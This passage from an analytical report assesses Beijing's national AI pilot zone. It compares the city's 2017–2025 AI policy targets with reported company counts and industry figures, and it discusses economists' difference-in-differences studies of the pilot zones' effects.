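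The compilation has no plan for Beijing's whole zone, partly because the Ministry did not require a construction plan when Beijing applied. It has none for Shanghai either, which the Ministry approved in May 2019. But it also includes only general AI plans for Shenzhen and Guangzhou, which the Ministry approved under new rules that required a construction plan. Those two cities must have sent the Ministry one, so Beijing could have an unpublished plan too.

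Without a plan, it is hard to say which measures belonged to the zone. Haidian's fifteen measures are clearly linked to it, because Haidian named the zone as a reason for them. The academy and the road tests came before the designation, and Beijing would probably have continued both without it. The zone remained an official aim in the Commission's draft *Implementation Plan for a Globally Influential Source of AI Innovation (2023–2025)*, which mentions building it to a high standard in its opening lines.

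Beijing's yearly reports on the zone are not public either. The guidelines require the city to send them to the Ministry but do not require it to publish them, so Beijing may still have written them. The Ministry has not published an evaluation of Beijing's zone.

There is also no public record of a social experiment in Beijing of the kind the guidelines describe, in which researchers follow AI's effects on jobs, incomes and behaviour over several years. The city had called for faster research on AI and employment in 2017. Its road tests produced systematic data on the cars' safety, but not on how self-driving might affect professional drivers' jobs or pay.

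## What became of the targets, 2020 to 2026

Neither the city, the Commission nor the Ministry appears to have published a review of the 2020 goals. The nearest substitute is the opening of the city's 2021 to 2025 plan for high-precision industries. In it, the municipal government reported that these industries' value added was 988.58 billion yuan in 2020, and that their share of the city's economy had risen by more than two percentage points since 2018. The figures combine AI with the other high-precision industries, so AI's part in the growth is unknown. Most other evidence comes from later documents, often written by departments with an interest in a good result.

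### The goals for 2020

The guiding opinions called for Beijing's AI to reach the world advanced level overall and to lead in some key technologies. *Beijing leads the country in AI, technological innovation* (Chen, 2023) reports that the city ranked first in China for AI papers, AI companies and computing power in the economy bureau's white paper for 2022. But a national ranking doesn't show whether Beijing met a global goal, and the city was already ahead of other Chinese cities in 2017.

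Beijing Municipal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2025), on the city's investment website, makes the bigger claim that Beijing has led the world in AI research output for ten consecutive years. The website exists to attract investors, and the volume of research is a poor guide to its quality. If the claim is right, Beijing already led before it had an AI policy.

The 2017 goal was for Beijing to reach the world advanced level overall by 2020. In its draft plan for 2023 to 2025, the Commission aimed for only "some" technologies and applied research to reach that level by 2025. It would hardly have lowered the goal if it thought the city had met it. The draft also repeated the aim of leading the world in some core technologies, but this is weaker evidence of a shortfall because Chinese plans often restate old goals.

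The standard had also risen. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three months later, Beijing promised to help its leading companies build models to match it, according to China Daily's *Beijing: Supporting Leading Companies to Build Large Models to Match ChatGPT* (2023). A city that matched the best in image recognition in 2020 could still have been behind in language models by 2023.

The best candidates for landmark results came after the deadline. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its trillion-parameter Wudao model in 2021. According to Huanqiu, *Nature* later published the academy's paper on Emu3, a single model that can both interpret and generate text, images and video. The academy was founded during the period the guiding opinions covered, so the opinions may have contributed to these results.

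The evidence on researchers is mostly recent too. Wang (2026) reported in China City News that Beijing had about 15,000 AI scholars in 2025, 30 percent of China's total. The city also had 148 people on AI 2000, a list of the world's most influential AI scholars, which was more than 40 percent of the Chinese names. Without comparable counts for 2017 or 2020, we can't tell how much these numbers have grown. In 2023 the Commission still described the city as short of high-level talent.

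The goal for companies was easy to meet because the city asked only for "a number of" distinctive, innovative ones. Baidu and Megvii were already in Beijing in 2017. The number of listed AI companies grew from 12 in the economy commission's 2018 white paper to 46 in 2024 and nearly 60 in 2025. Listings are easier to verify than the number of startups, but deciding which listed companies count as AI still takes judgment. The 2018 white paper included the online retailer JD.com, under smart homes.

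Beijing probably met the goal of becoming an AI innovation centre "in its first shape", since it had the country's largest group of AI companies and institutes and, from 2018, the academy. The goal of making AI an important new source of growth is harder to assess. Later figures show a large industry, but they measure output, which includes the cost of goods and services bought from other companies. They therefore cannot simply be divided by the city's gross domestic product, which measures value added.

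### Why the company counts do not form a series

| Date | AI companies in Beijing | Source of the count | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Nearly 400 | The Commission's director | Not given |
| May 2018 | 1,070 | Economy commission's white paper | 26 percent |
| October 2022 | 1,048 | Economy bureau's white paper | 29 percent |
| 2024 | Over 2,400 | 2024 white paper | About half |
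| 2025 | Over 2,500 | 2025 white paper | About half |

The Commission's director gave no definition with his figure of nearly 400. The 2018 white paper covers a wider range of companies. Its lists of AI companies include a maker of commercial dishwashers, a smart-curtain company and a seller of self-service coffee.

The economy bureau's 2022 total is slightly lower than the 2018 total because the bureau counted only "core" AI companies in 2022. The difference therefore doesn't show that Beijing lost AI companies during the boom.

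Growth cannot explain all of the next jump either. Beijing Municipal Government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024) reports that the 2024 white paper counted over 2,400 companies, an increase of more than 9 percent in a year. That implies about 2,200 companies in 2023, twice as many as the economy bureau had counted in October 2022. The economy department produced the 2018 and 2022 editions of the white paper, but the Commission and the Zhongguancun committee issued the one for 2025. The new compilers may well have used a broader definition of an AI company.

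Beijing's share of the national total has the same problem. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted more than 6,000 AI companies in China in 2025. Beijing's 2,500 would be about 42 percent of that, rather than half.

### The plan for 2023 to 2025

In its draft, the Commission names a second national AI zone that the city wanted to develop, alongside the pilot zone. This is the AI "innovation application" zone, a title that the industry ministry gave Beijing in 2021. The similarly named pilot zone title came from a different ministry.

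In the draft, the Commission lists four main problems: weak original innovation, dependence on others for some key technologies, a shortage of top talent, and fragmented commercial applications. The first three were already in the 2018 white paper. Five years of policy had not removed them, although the Commission was also arguing for more public money and so had a reason to stress them.

One of its proposals was to explore a special fund for AI. Beijing, the first pilot zone, may therefore still have had no such fund in 2023, although the Ministry had made one a condition for new zones in 2019. The Commission also wanted a task force under the vice-mayor for science and technology, much like the coordination group of 2017.

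The city announced the final plan on 30 May 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The plan kept the draft's main industry targets. It can be checked against figures, unlike the guiding opinions.

| Target for 2025 | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Core AI industry of 300 billion yuan | Nearly 350 billion in 2024; over 450 billion expected for 2025 |
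| Growth of over 10 percent a year | Over 12 percent in 2024; 25.3 percent in the first half of 2025 |
| Related industries of over 1 trillion yuan | No published figure found |
| 5 to 10 new unicorns | 36 unicorns in 2024, about 40 in 2025 |
| Over 10,000 high-level scholars (in the draft) | About 15,000 AI scholars in 2025 |

A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion. The totals do not show how many unicorns were new, because companies leave the list when they go public or fall below that value. "High-level scholars" and "AI scholars" may not be the same group.

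The 2024 white paper forecast that the core industry would pass 300 billion yuan that year, a year ahead of plan. Growth of 12 percent to 300 billion implies an industry of about 268 billion in 2023, which would have reached 324 billion by 2025 at the plan's minimum growth rate of 10 percent. The city could therefore meet its 2025 size target while missing its growth target.

Beijing seems to have fallen short on chips. The Commission's draft called for the city to have largely secured its own supply of AI chips and cleared other technical bottlenecks by 2025. In January 2026 the city set a goal of basic self-sufficiency in computing power within about two years. The two goals are worded differently, but Beijing would not have needed the second if it had already solved its chip problem.

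In the draft, the Commission also wanted "inclusive and prudent" supervision, meaning that officials would give new technology room to develop while watching for risks. It linked the pilot zone directly to research on AI ethics, safety rules and social governance, and proposed that experts re-examine ethics reviews of high-risk research. The final plan, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), kept this second review.

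### From 300 billion yuan to a trillion

Officials later raised the 2024 figure for the core industry to nearly 350 billion yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025). Wang and Kang's *Beijing's AI Industry to Exceed 450 Billion Yuan This Year* (2025) cites the 2025 white paper's figure of 215.22 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, up 25.3 percent from a year earlier. The first half of 2024 therefore came to about 172 billion, or 344 billion at an annual rate, which supports the higher figure.

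The city describes its 450 billion yuan for 2025 as about half of China's core AI industry. But the industry ministry expected a national total of over 1.2 trillion yuan, which would make Beijing's share closer to 38 percent. The city and the ministry probably used different definitions. The city's claim is less reliable because Beijing has an interest in being seen as China's leading AI city.

On 5 January 2026 Beijing announced an action plan to take the core industry past 1 trillion yuan in about two years. The city's development and reform commission, which handles economic planning, presented it. Among its other goals, Wang lists:

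- a computing cluster with about 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips
- 100 model applications of AI
- investment funds worth at least 200 billion yuan
- at least 10 more listed AI companies and 20 more unicorns

The industry would have to grow by almost 50 percent a year for two years to go from 450 billion yuan to a trillion. The city's target for 2026 is over 550 billion yuan, or growth of about 22 percent, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). If the industry only just met that target, it would have to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027 to reach a trillion. Either the city expects growth to speed up suddenly, or it will count more companies, or one of the two targets is not a serious forecast.

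### The pilot zone drops out of the city's plans

Beijing has continued to publish AI plans at a fast pace. In July 2024 three departments issued an "AI+" plan to spread AI across the economy. Its targets for the end of 2025 were three to five advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), 100 good models for particular industries and 1,000 successful applications. Wang's Chinese text names one of the three departments as the Commission and the Zhongguancun committee together. The two also appear under a joint name on the 2025 white paper, so they have evidently merged, although it is unclear when.

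The joint body then worked on AI for scientific research. Its 2025 draft, the Commission's *Action Plan for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2025–2027)*, set a goal of deep use of AI in at least four fields, including medicine and new materials. In July 2026, less than a year after the final version, the Beijing Municipal Government published its *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)*, which explains a new plan on the same subject. The new plan contains 18 tasks, several of them on laboratories that run experiments automatically.

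These newer documents rarely mention the pilot zone. The Commission cited it in 2023, but its 2025 draft opens instead with the aim of becoming a globally influential source of AI innovation. Two city government plans for 2026 to 2030 omit the zone. In its plan for a modern industrial system, the city government promises a "global AI innovation highland" and sets a target of over 90 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030. Its digital economy plan mentions neither the Ministry's zone nor the industry ministry's.

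Officials are still interested in national titles. The digital economy plan promotes a national pilot zone for data and national bases for testing AI applications in medicine, manufacturing and education. The 2019 title seems to have stopped being useful as newer ones arrived, though there is no sign that the Ministry withdrew it.

The digital economy plan also returns to promises from 2017. The city wants to advance local legislation on AI, review the ethics of AI research and protect people's right to appeal against decisions made by algorithms. It promises to respond to AI's effects on jobs, without saying how. Nearly nine years after the guiding opinions, the city had still not passed a general law on AI.

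The Ministry had planned about 20 pilot zones nationwide by 2023, but the total stands at 18, according to the AI consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of academic research.

### Studies of the pilot zones

Economists have tried to measure the zones' effects using difference-in-differences. They take the change in pilot cities after approval and subtract the change in other cities over the same period. The remainder is the estimated effect of the policy, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Because the Ministry approved the zones at different times, many researchers use a staggered version, which measures each pilot city's change from its own approval date.

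Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, compared 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and found that the policy raised an index of urban resilience, a city's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, by 0.038. The practical size of this effect depends on how the index is built. The pandemic, which covered much of the period after approval, also complicates the result. Pilot cities tend to be large and rich, and may have coped with the pandemic differently for reasons unrelated to AI.

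Ren and He (2025), in *Urban Digital-Intelligent Development and Firms' New Quality Productive Forces*, used data on 2,860 listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They found that the zones increased companies' "new quality productive forces", the Chinese leadership's term for productivity based on advanced technology. The zones did this through more government subsidies for digital projects, more skilled staff, faster digitalisation and more efficient supply chains. The effect was stronger in high-tech industries and in places with a better business environment. If subsidies explain part of the gain, a city might have achieved the same by spending the money without a national title.

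Lin (2026), in *Enhancing Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Technology via Innovation-Driven Policies*, measured an outcome closer to the zones' purpose and found that the zones improved companies' AI technology. Studies also differ in which zones they cover. Wan and Li, in *How do AI pilot policies affect urban carbon emissions?*, found lower emissions in pilot cities, but they apparently studied the industry ministry's zones.

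All these studies face a selection problem. The Ministry deliberately chose cities that already had strong AI research and a large AI industry, and these cities might have pulled ahead without approval. Ren and He nevertheless treat approval as an outside shock. Researchers usually address this problem by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends before approval, matching pilot cities with similar ones elsewhere, or repeating the calculation with false approval dates. Wan and Li report that their result held after a series of robustness tests.

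These checks can make an average more believable, but they help little with Beijing because no city outside the programme resembles it. Shanghai, the closest match, also became a pilot zone, as did Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Beijing's other measures, such as the academy and Haidian's grants, began at about the same time as the designation, so it would be hard to separate the designation's effect from theirs even with a perfect comparison.

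Beijing is at most one of 18 pilot zones in a study of cities, so the average effect could be positive even if the designation changed nothing in Beijing. Studies of listed companies probably give Beijing more weight, because so many of those companies have their headquarters there. But they had access to the city's universities, investors and ministries long before 2019.
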